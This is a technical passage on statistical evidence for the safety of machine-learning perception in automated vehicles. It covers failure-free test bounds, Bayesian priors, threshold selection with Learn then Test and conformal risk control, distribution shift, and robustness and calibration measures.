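A correct formula still gives a wrong answer if the team adjusts the test to the results, for example by testing many versions on the same set. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all fail at exactly the limit of one in 1,000, and the team tests each on the same 5,000 units, allowing at most one failure. Each version has about a 4% chance of passing. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 56%. Versions of one detector share many failures, so the real figure is probably lower, but the team doesn't know by how much.

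The simplest remedy is to pick the best version on one set and test it once on another. The team can also divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 versions, which leaves 0.25% for each and raises the number of units that must be tested without a failure from 2,995 to 5,989. Dividing the 5% works only if all the versions existed before the test.

Another mistake is to choose when to stop testing based on the results. Suppose the emergency brake team plans to drive 2,370 hours and allow one false object, but declares success at 1,500 hours if it has seen none. Either rule alone would pass a camera exactly at the limit 5% of the time, but using both passes it 7.6% of the time. If the team also extends the test to 3,150 hours after a second false object and to 3,880 after a third, the figure rises to about 11%.

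Betschinske and colleagues count such extensions as p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis, intentionally or not, until it gives the desired result. They note a dispute over whether Bayesian methods avoid the problem. A developer who wants to limit how often a bad detector passes has to account for the stopping rule under either approach, even though a Bayesian probability means the same thing whenever the team stops.

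The team can also change what it measures. If the camera produces three false objects that last 10, 11 and 13 frames, someone may suggest that only objects lasting at least 15 frames are dangerous, which reduces the count to zero. There may be good physical reasons for that threshold, but the team should have found them before it saw the data. The same goes for excluding a failure because the fog was too thick for the contract's assumptions. That can be legitimate if the team applies the same visibility limit to all the hours, including those without failures.

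### Using earlier knowledge

A developer rarely starts from nothing. It may have simulation results, or experience with an earlier camera. Bayesian estimation can include this knowledge in the prior. With a flat prior and a clean run of n units, the probability that the true value is at most p0 becomes

1 − (1 − p0)ⁿ⁺¹

For a failure rate of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, this takes 2,994 units without a failure, one fewer than before. If a more favourable prior has the same effect as 1,000 earlier units without a failure, the team needs 1,994 new ones. Expressing the prior as a number of units makes it easier to criticise, because anyone can ask where those 1,000 units came from and whether they resemble the new ones.

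Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that a complete prior specifies far more than anyone knows. An engineer may have grounds for being 90% confident that the failure rate is below some value, but not for the exact shape of a curve over all possible rates. With few or no failures in the data, that shape can determine the result. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only statements that the assessor can defend. It then finds the prior consistent with those statements that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

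The statements in their example are that the failure rate meets an engineering goal g with probability θ, and that it can't be lower than some very small floor. If the test produces no failures, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts all the good systems exactly at g, where a clean run is least likely for them, and all the others just above the limit L, where a clean run is most likely. After t hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within L is at least

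θ · e^(−gt) / [θ · e^(−gt) + (1 − θ) · e^(−Lt)]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for t gives

t = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (L − g)

Unlike γ, c is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior and the test.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to deaths per mile. The goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim was that the car is at least as safe as they are. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence in the claim, while 476 million are needed if prior confidence is 10%. The conventional calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million.

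For the emergency brake's camera, with a goal of a tenth of the limit and c = 95%, the formula gives these values.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Hours needed with no persistent false object |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,860 |
| 50% | about 1,640 |
| 90% | about 415 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the danger of relying on a prior. A developer who is already 95% sure that the goal is met needs no test, because the prior contains the conclusion. Here, a prior reduces the test driving needed only if it is above about 56%, and a prior that high needs its own evidence.

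A single failure can also eliminate the saving in test hours. The worst prior then puts the good cameras at the floor, where a false object is almost impossible, so seeing one is strong evidence against the camera. With 90% prior confidence and a floor of one false object per million hours, the team needs about 4,180 hours in total if it sees one false object, compared with 2,370 by the conventional method. With a floor of one per 100,000 hours, it needs about 3,040. The choice of floor, which made no difference in the clean run, now changes the total by more than 1,000 hours. Zhao and colleagues found a similar jump in their example. With 43 deaths in the data, their method required 78.9 billion miles to support a rate 20% below that of human drivers, while a flat prior required 6.4 billion.

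How much an earlier version's miles count towards the case for new software depends on how confident the developer is that the new version is no worse. In the same example, the earlier version has driven 69 million miles without a death. With 99% confidence that the new version is no worse, the developer has to drive it another 19 million miles. With only 80% confidence, the developer needs 170 million, more than the first version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that there was strong prior confidence in the first version itself, whereas the case for the new one depends on the comparison. More miles without a death on the old version eventually weaken the case for the new one, because the better the old version looks, the easier it is to believe that the new one is worse.

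Cautious inputs don't guarantee a cautious result. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is not the worst case for the expected failure rate, so using it there gives too optimistic an answer. In a related example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor fails once after a long clean run. If the log records only that it failed, a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence. If the log also records whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no amount of testing restores it, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor never makes that type of error. To restore confidence, the assessor has to justify a separate floor for each type.

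So the less detailed log gives the more favourable result. For the emergency brake, the developer should record false objects and missed pedestrians separately, even though a single failure count would make the statistics easier.

### How much testing can establish

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this approach, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a failure-free test says about the time ahead. With no prior knowledge, the probability that a system runs for another t hours without a failure after t₀ clean hours is

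t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,500 hours of testing without a persistent false object, the emergency brake's camera therefore has only a 50% chance of running another 1,500 hours without one, and a 95% chance of running another 79. This is consistent with the bound of one every 500 hours, which is a modest claim. For a 50% chance of running a billion hours without a persistent false object, the developer would need a billion hours of testing without one.

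Prior knowledge could close the gap only if it were almost as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should have an even chance of running a million hours without a failure. To conclude this after testing the system for 1,000 hours, the developer must have more or less believed it from the start. They also doubt that a good development process can justify such a belief. If a process has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, the 90% prior confidence that cuts the camera test to 415 hours requires eight earlier cameras, all comparable and all shown to meet the goal, and few developers will have that many.

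Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A computer that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand such computers running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

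Developers are unlikely to reach the target much faster by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first and sixth fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns in a real command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

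Butler and Finelli call failure rates above 10⁻³ per hour low reliability, those from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ moderate, and anything below that ultrareliability. In the running example, the camera's limit on false objects falls in the low-reliability range, the car's limit on false braking in the moderate range, and the acceptable rate of serious injury in the ultrareliable range. The team can test the camera because the chain of probabilities and the radar check raise its target failure rate by five orders of magnitude. The difficulty that this test avoids remains in finding evidence for the probabilities in the chain and for the radar check.

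Later standards still include statistical testing but acknowledge its limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its strictest level, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Doubts about the measurement itself

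A confidence bound covers only the luck of the draw. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, tried to include other reasons for doubt, such as a poorly calibrated model or gaps in the test data. They used subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with the three adding up to 1. For r results in favour and s against,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

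The uncertainty u shrinks with more data. A second opinion can express how far to trust the first. If the second opinion has belief b_T, the original belief and disbelief shrink to b_T · b and b_T · d, and the amount they lose is added to u.

Herd and Burton trained a neural network on a public set of German road signs and measured how well it recognised construction signs, which should make a motorway pilot hand control back to the driver. It recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, so its recall, the share of real signs that it finds, was 98%. The corresponding opinion was 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty. Herd and Burton give a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1% for the true recall, but those limits match a 99% interval. The 95% interval is about 96.2% to 98.9%.

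They then discounted this opinion for calibration, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. The score was good, at 0.004, but the interval still widened to 94–99.4%. Finally, they varied the share of required conditions that the test set covers. At 99% coverage, the lower end of the interval was 91%, and at 90% coverage it was 70%.

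They conclude that single values tend to overstate performance and that a safety argument should claim a recall of no more than 94% for the network. Ordinary statistics supports the warning about single values. If the images are independent, ten misses in 480 give an exact binomial lower bound on recall of 96.5% at γ = 95%. The bound is lower if several images show the same physical sign.

The further drop to 94% is less convincing. Discounting always turns belief into uncertainty, so it could not have narrowed the interval, whatever the experiment found. It is also unclear why calibration should affect recall, since the network found 470 of the 480 signs regardless of how well its confidence scores match reality. The 94% figure is the lower end of an interval that extends to 99.4%, not an upper limit. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to check how well these intervals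 capture the real statistical uncertainty.

Incomplete coverage is a better reason for doubt, because a recall measured on dry roads may not hold on snowy ones. But the 70% does not estimate how the network performs in the missing conditions, since the calculation gives the same interval whether the network would recognise every construction sign in snow or none of them.

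## Testing whether a target met in one condition holds in another

The bounds calculated so far hold only if the test units and the inputs the vehicle meets later are independent draws from the same distribution. A detector tested only on clear days can meet its target at γ = 99% and still exceed the limit in rain. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the test data and later inputs.

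ISO 21448 requires the developer to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which may include rain, glare or long distances. But Patel and Jung point out that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not cover any other. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to identify when an AI system meets its safety requirements on only part of the input space, and to report this to the people developing the rest of the system.

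Testing on a mix of conditions doesn't show whether a component meets its target in each one. The detector in the earlier rain example had an overall error rate of 0.39%, within the 0.5% limit, but its error rate in rain was 4%, eight times the limit.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found a similar pattern in BDD100K, a large public set of driving images. Their camera detector found 65.3% of the people overall and 65.0% in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They class the fog result as one where performance looks adequate but the data are scarce, and suggest restricting deployment or collecting more data. However, 5 out of 22 doesn't look adequate. If the 22 people are treated as independent, the 95% interval for recall is about 8% to 45%. More images would narrow that interval but are unlikely to bring recall up to 65%.

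### Selecting a threshold with Learn then Test

Some detectors calculate an uncertainty value for each object they report, and the vehicle ignores objects whose value exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold rejects more wrong detections but also more correct ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, showed how to choose such a setting so that an error rate stays within a limit α at a stated confidence level:

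1. Before looking at the selection data, the team fixes α, γ and a list of candidate thresholds. For uncertainty thresholds, the list runs from the lowest to the highest.
2. Starting with the lowest, the team supposes that the candidate's true error rate is above α. It then calculates a p-value, which limits how likely a result as good as the measured one would be in that case.
3. If the p-value is at most 1 − γ, the candidate passes and the team moves on to the next.
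4. When a candidate fails, the team stops and uses the last one that passed. If the lowest candidate fails, the team has no threshold it can use.

Testing many candidates on the same data normally raises the chance of a lucky pass, as with the 20 detector versions in the last section. The fixed order prevents this because the team can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad candidate in the list passes, which has probability at most 1 − γ.

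The p-value has to work for error rates that are averages of fractions, such as the share of wrong detections in each frame. Angelopoulos and colleagues use

p = min{ e^(−n·h(m, α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n·r⌉) }, with h(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here r is the measured average over n independent units, and m is the smaller of r and α. Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n trials that each fail with probability α, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 1,500 units and a limit of 1%, a measured rate of 0.4% gives a p-value of about 0.02 and passes at γ = 95%, while a rate of 0.5% gives about 0.10 and fails.

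Conformal risk control is a related method that needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting for which

n/(n + 1) · r + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one unit. With B = 1 and a limit of 1%, 99 units without an error are enough, compared with 299 for Learn then Test at γ = 95%. But the limit holds only on average over repeated draws of the calibration data, the data used to choose the setting. In one of their examples, which marks tumour tissue in images, the limit was 10%. The miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits came out above 10%. A developer who calibrates once and sells the result gets one of those splits.

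Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. A loss based on missed objects meets this requirement, because accepting more detections can't create a miss. But the share of detections that are wrong can rise under a stricter threshold, which may remove a correct detection and keep a wrong one. Learn then Test can be used with both losses.

### Moving the threshold to another condition

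Patel and Jung used Learn then Test to select thresholds in one condition, then tested them unchanged in another. Their lidar detector consists of four PointPillars networks, trained from different random starting points, and reports a car only if at least three of them find it. They used two measures of uncertainty. One rises as the networks disagree more about the position and size of the box, and the other rises as their confidence that a car is there falls. They trained one detector on KITTI and another on nuScenes, a public dataset of scenes lasting about 20 seconds.

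The target limits the false acceptance proportion, which is the share of wrong detections among those accepted in a frame, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance. They also set two looser exploratory limits, 5% and 10%, to see where the test would give a clear answer.

For each transfer, they calculated a 95% interval for the false acceptance proportion in the new condition. The target is "applicable" there if the whole interval lies within the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval lies above it, and "not determined" if the interval includes values on both sides. If the units are independent, the probability of wrongly declaring a target applicable is at most 2.5%, and so is the probability of wrongly declaring it not applicable.

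The test reached a decision in 168 of 240 cases when every frame was counted as an independent unit. Patel and Jung repeated each transfer on five random splits of the same recordings, so the 240 cases are not separate findings. At the 1% limit, only one transfer, that of a threshold on box disagreement from nuScenes to KITTI, had the result "not applicable" on all five splits, and no change of weather gave that result. At the exploratory limit of 10%, thresholds moved into far distance and into rain exceeded the limit on at least four splits for at least one measure of uncertainty. Thresholds moved in the opposite directions met the limit on all five splits.

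Thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The transfer probably explains little of this loss, since thresholds selected directly in the new condition kept a median of at most 33%. On nuScenes, where the networks had about half their planned training, the detector matched 40% of the annotated cars before any threshold was applied. If a threshold kept 29% of those matches, the planner would receive detections for about 12% of the annotated cars.

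A detector that accepts a detection in fewer than 1% of frames would meet the 1% limit even if every accepted detection were wrong, so the developer also has to report what share of correct detections the detector still accepts.

### A separation score can hide the change

Developers often judge an uncertainty measure by how well it separates wrong detections from correct ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. The table lists four transfers with "not applicable" outcomes in the frame count.

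| Transfer | Separation score | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain the score rose slightly, but the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 to 0.17 with a threshold chosen for the 10% limit. The threshold still rejected about the same shares of wrong and correct detections, but the share of detections that were wrong before it was applied had risen from 33% to 42%. That increase alone would raise the share of wrong detections among all accepted detections by almost exactly the observed amount, from 12% to 17%. The average per frame rose more because the wrong detections were also distributed differently across the frames.

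The move from nuScenes to KITTI failed for another reason. Separation was much better on KITTI, but uncertainty values were lower overall, so the same threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. The detector also changed, because each dataset had its own trained networks. A developer who retrains a detector should therefore select its threshold again, even if the separation score has improved.

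### Frames and recorded sequences

These results treat each frame as independent, although annotated frames in nuScenes are only half a second apart. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as one unit, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided. All 5 were applicable, and all were on nuScenes at the 10% limit. The transfers that had exceeded the limit in rain and at far distance became undecided.

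The datasets are too small to support a 1% limit. By the zero-failure bound, that limit needs at least 299 sequences to select a threshold and 368 to test it. The test needs more because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. The nuScenes validation set supplies 68 sequences for selection and 67 for testing. Even if all 67 test sequences were free of accepted wrong detections, they could support a limit of only about 5.4%. Rain has 9 to 12 sequences in each part, too few even for the 10% limit, which needs 29 for selection and 36 for testing.

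Testing the 1% limit in rain would take at least 667 rainy sequences, counting both parts. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of recording. The difficulty is making the sequences independent. Patel and Jung admit that some nuScenes scenes come from the same drive, so even the count of 67 may overstate the number of independent sequences.

The rain result is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that rain caused the increase. It rests on 24 rain scenes, which also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. Some "wrong" detections may also be real cars that the annotators missed. At one KITTI threshold, 1,536 of the accepted detections counted as wrong had little or no overlap with any labelled car and none with labelled objects of other classes. Patel and Jung did not check how many of these were real cars.

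### Correcting for a shift without new test data

Collecting hundreds of sequences per condition is expensive, so it would help if a developer could adjust the clear-weather result for rain. Weighted conformal prediction does something similar. Ordinary conformal prediction adds a margin to a model's output so that the resulting range contains the true answer with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested the ordinary method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Ranges designed to be right 90% of the time were right 90.2% of the time on similar data, but only 82.2% after the inputs were deliberately shifted. Weighting each calibration point by how much more common such inputs had become raised the figure to 90.8%.

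This is the same correction as importance sampling, and it also assumes that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. It likewise needs accurate weights and data on every kind of input, but data from clear weather alone contain no rainy scenes to weight. The developer could describe the scenes more coarsely, such as by the distance and number of cars, so that clear and rainy scenes overlap. But the developer would then have to assume that rain doesn't change the error rate for a given distance and number of cars, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

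Large weights also make the data less informative. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of inputs becomes 21 times as common and the rest hardly changes. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then only as tight as it would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller. If the group grew from 0.05% to 1.05% of inputs, a common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, would put the loss in effective sample size at only about 17%. The rule of thumb reflects the typical spread of the weights and gives no guarantee, so a safety argument shouldn't use it in place of the bound.

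*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage under an unknown shift. For independent data with equal weights, coverage falls by at most twice the average total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration points and that of the new point. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound suits gradual drift, but even a distance of 0.005 could double an allowed error rate of 1%. Between clear weather and rain the distance is 1, because "it is raining" has probability 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the bound gives no protection. The paper also has a tighter bound based only on the model's errors, but measuring how those errors change would require labelled data from the rain.

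More recent methods have similar requirements. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assumes that the weights are given, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that estimated weights introduce errors that must be controlled separately. The developer still has to test in any condition missing from the calibration data.

### More data, a narrower ODD or a changed system

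Patel and Jung connect each outcome with a response.

| Outcome | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Applicable | Use the threshold if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Select a threshold for this condition or a common one for several, add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle, or restrict the function or the ODD |
| Not determined | Record more independent sequences and treat the condition as unverified |
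| No threshold selected | Record more data in the original condition or ask for a different share of the vehicle's allowed risk |

More test data helps when the sample is too small. It helps much less when the true error rate is close to the limit, because the interval may keep including values on both sides of it. If the detector is clearly over the limit, more data will only confirm that.

If a common threshold meets the limit in every condition and each frame belongs to exactly one condition, the overall false acceptance proportion also meets the limit, because it can't exceed the worst condition's. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how often each condition, such as rain, occurs. The data within each condition must still resemble the data seen in operation. However, the hardest condition sets the threshold for all of them, so the detector rejects more correct detections in easy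 conditions.

A separate threshold for each condition avoids this but can produce too many false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) applied conformal risk control to a camera detector that was allowed to miss 20% of objects on average. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in every weather class of that dataset. On another dataset, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night with a threshold calibrated on clear days. Night thresholds brought misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No planner could act on all of those, so the detector or its sensors would need to change. Lowering the threshold also can't recover every missed object, since the detector didn't find 11% to 18% of objects at any setting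 they used.

Separate thresholds also require the car to recognise the condition while driving. Taylor and colleagues tried weather estimators that used only the camera, and these failed to identify fog.

Restricting the ODD is often the quickest response. But a developer who tests 20 conditions and keeps only those that pass may keep some that passed by luck, as can happen when testing many versions of a detector. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error among the outcomes an argument relies on. Dividing it among all 20 conditions raises the minimum for a 1% limit from 368 test sequences per condition to 666. A developer who commits in advance to releasing the car only if all 20 conditions pass doesn't need this correction, because any bad condition would have to pass its own test for the car to be released.

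The car can still encounter an excluded condition. If rain starts during a journey, the car has to recognise it and hand over control or stop safely, and it still depends on the detector until it has done so.

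## Measuring specific weaknesses and run-time checks

Suppose two versions of the camera in the hypothetical emergency brake each produce one persistent false object every 2,000 hours. One version's mistakes have many causes, such as shadows, puddles and reflections, while the other's all happen at the same type of steel gantry. If the road authority puts up more of these gantries, only the second version's failure rate will rise. The road test does little to help the team tell the two versions apart, because a clean run of 1,500 hours contains no false objects to study.

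Burton expects direct measurement of the failure rate to be too weak by itself in most cases, and distinguishes four categories of evidence.

| Category | What the team measures | In the invented brake |
|---|---|---|
| Direct failure rate | How often the component breaks its guarantees | Persistent false objects per hour |
| Insufficiencies of the model | Properties of the network that could lead to failures | Whether false objects cluster at gantries |
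| Operation-time measures | The share of errors that run-time checks catch | The share of false objects that the radar vetoes |
| Design-time measures | Whether a change to the data or design reduced the weakness | False objects at gantries before and after adding gantry images to the training set |

### From training data to false braking

Burton's causal model connects these categories. He adapts it from a general model of dependability by Avizienis and co-authors, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state and the erroneous state to a failure. For the invented brake, the chain could run as follows:

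1. The training set contains hardly any gantries (the cause).
2. The network has learned to treat a dark bar across the lane as the back of a lorry (the insufficiency).
3. The car approaches a gantry in low sun (the triggering condition), and the camera reports a stopped lorry for ten frames (the model error).
4. The radar check confirms the lorry, and the car brakes (the system failure).

The same error can have different causes that need different remedies. In Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, false detections may come from spurious correlations in the training data, which plausibility checks can help with. They may also come from a change in the inputs, for which he lists detecting unfamiliar inputs as a remedy.

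There is no agreed list of insufficiencies. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that there are several competing lists, and that ISO/PAS 8800 groups robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness as properties of the model. Good scores on such properties can still be irrelevant to safety. Burton requires the developer to argue that each property correlates with the safety-relevant failures that remain. Most of the measures below have trouble meeting this requirement.

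### Error distribution

The simplest addition to the overall rate is the worst rate in any condition. If U_c is the upper confidence bound on the failure probability in condition c, the evidence function is

E(S, M) = 1 − max U_c, taken over all conditions c

A high value means that no listed condition is much worse than the target allows. It can be misleading when a condition includes a group with a much higher failure rate. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, but one in 40 of the night's pedestrians wears dark clothes, and the detector misses 40% of them. That group accounts for half of all misses at night, but splitting the results by time of day doesn't reveal it.

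Splitting the results by distance is useful for an emergency brake. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes reporting the greatest distance at which a detector's confidence is consistently above a threshold. It estimates the average and variance of detection quality at each distance, in clear daylight, rainy daylight and two kinds of rainy night. The variance changes with distance, so an overall average can hide distances at which the detector finds a car in one frame and loses it in the next.

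Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. *EPSM* (2025) weights object and lane errors by their potential risk, and on a dataset of simulated accidents it identified safety-critical errors that precision and recall missed. The weights depend on a theory about which errors cause crashes, so a developer would have to show that detectors with better weighted scores also cause fewer dangerous manoeuvres.

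### Robustness to tested disturbances

To test robustness, a team adds disturbances such as noise, blur or artificial fog to its images, at strengths it derives from the ODD and the sensor's data sheet, and measures how much performance remains. A common way to express this is

retained performance = score on disturbed images / score on clean images

The ratio favours mediocre detectors. A detector that falls from 60% to 57% retains 95% of its performance, while one that falls from 99% to 90% retains only 91%, even though it scores far higher both with and without the disturbance. The team should set its target for the disturbed score rather than for the ratio.

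In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether artificial weather is a good stand-in for real weather. They took many networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same clear-weather images, and compared the networks' scores under 15 artificial disturbances with their scores on real photographs of night, rain, snow and fog.

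| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that artificial disturbances are a reliable proxy on the whole, and that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. That goes too far for a safety argument. Scores in artificial fog explain only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog, and predict them less well than scores in artificial frost do. A correlation also concerns the ranking of networks, not the level of their scores. If every network lost 10 points in artificial snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial result would still be far too optimistic. And the comparison covers networks of very different quality. A developer choosing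 between two versions of one detector works within a much narrower range, where the correlation is probably weaker.

Resistance to deliberate attacks is not a substitute for measuring performance in real rain either. An adversarial perturbation is a slight change that someone makes to an input to make the network fail. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a trade-off between resisting such perturbations and coping with natural changes in the data, though it also finds cases where they help with both. A developer who trains a network against attacks therefore has to measure its performance in real rain again.

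### Certified robustness

Testing can find a disturbance that fools the network, but it can't show that none exists. Verification tools try to prove this for one image x at a time:

for all x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε in every pixel value: f(x′) = f(x)

Here f is the network's answer and ε is the largest permitted change. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool completes the proof.

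*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports what such tools can handle. One set of problems uses networks trained to be easy to certify, on tiny images of ten kinds of object. With changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, a standard network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. The wider network isn't necessarily less robust, because a low certified accuracy can also result from the tool's limits. The tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's images, compared with 6.6% for the standard network.

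The competition's object detector is a cut-down version of the YOLOv2 network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A 1920-by-1080 camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels. Verifiers must prove that at least one box still finds the same object. This guards against a missed object, but the network could satisfy the property while also reporting any number of false objects, so the certificate would provide no evidence against false braking. *LipSSD* (2026) also describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets.

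Randomised smoothing scales better. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and uses the most common answer. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, gives the radius within which the answer can't change as

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁))

σ is the strength of the noise, E₀ a lower confidence bound on the share of copies that get the leading answer, E₁ an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, E₀ = 0.99 and E₁ = 0.01, the radius is about 0.58. That is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. Spread evenly over the 6.2 million values of a full camera frame, it allows each to change by about 6% of one brightness level. The guarantee also belongs to the smoothed version, so the car would have to run the network perhaps a thousand times for every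 frame. A variant called median smoothing, which *LipSSD* describes, extends the approach to the boxes and classes of a detector.

Certified results are very sensitive to choices that look minor. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a tool certified an image classifier on 76 of 100 images against a sideways shear of size 0.1, but on 4 of 100 against a shear of size 0.2. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

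A developer who retrains a network therefore can't reuse its old certificate, even if accuracy hasn't changed. Training ten networks and keeping the most robust isn't safe either. On a second task, recognising frost in images of Mars, networks that did well on one half of the test images often did not do well on the other half (the correlation fell as low as 0.31). Each half had only 50 images, so chance may explain part of this discrepancy.

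None of these studies shows that a network with higher certified accuracy fails less often on the road. Until a study does, a certificate is good evidence that small pixel changes to the tested images won't cause failures, but poor evidence about failures involving gantries.

### Calibrated confidence

A planner that ignores detections below a confidence of 0.8 relies on the scores meaning something. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The team sorts n detections into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct detections:

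ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |correct_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, so a developer who wants a score to compare with a minimum target uses 1 − ECE. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) notes that standard training produces poorly calibrated networks and lists remedies such as temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant.

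Easy detections dominate the average. Suppose 99% of detections are perfectly calibrated, and the remaining 1%, all at gantries, have a confidence of 0.9 but are right only half the time. The average calibration error is then 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, which looks excellent. Missed pedestrians have no score, so they don't enter the calculation.

Temperature scaling can also reduce the measured calibration error without making the car safer. For a detector that gives each object one score, dividing all raw scores by the same constant leaves their order unchanged, so a planner with a readjusted threshold would accept the same objects as before, including the false ones. The relevant evidence is therefore the error rate among detections that the planner accepts, measured separately in each condition, and whether raising the threshold removes the false objects that last for ten frames.

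### Searching for triggering conditions

The measures so far need a list of conditions or disturbances. A semantic search looks for ones missing from that list. It describes each test scene in terms people understand, such as the height of a pedestrian, the time of day or the amount of clutter, then looks for combinations where the detector does badly. An engineer might plot each pedestrian's height against how well the detector's box fits, and notice some tall pedestrians whose boxes fit badly. If most of them are riding bicycles, the engineer can hypothesize that the detector does badly on cyclists and test this on new recordings.

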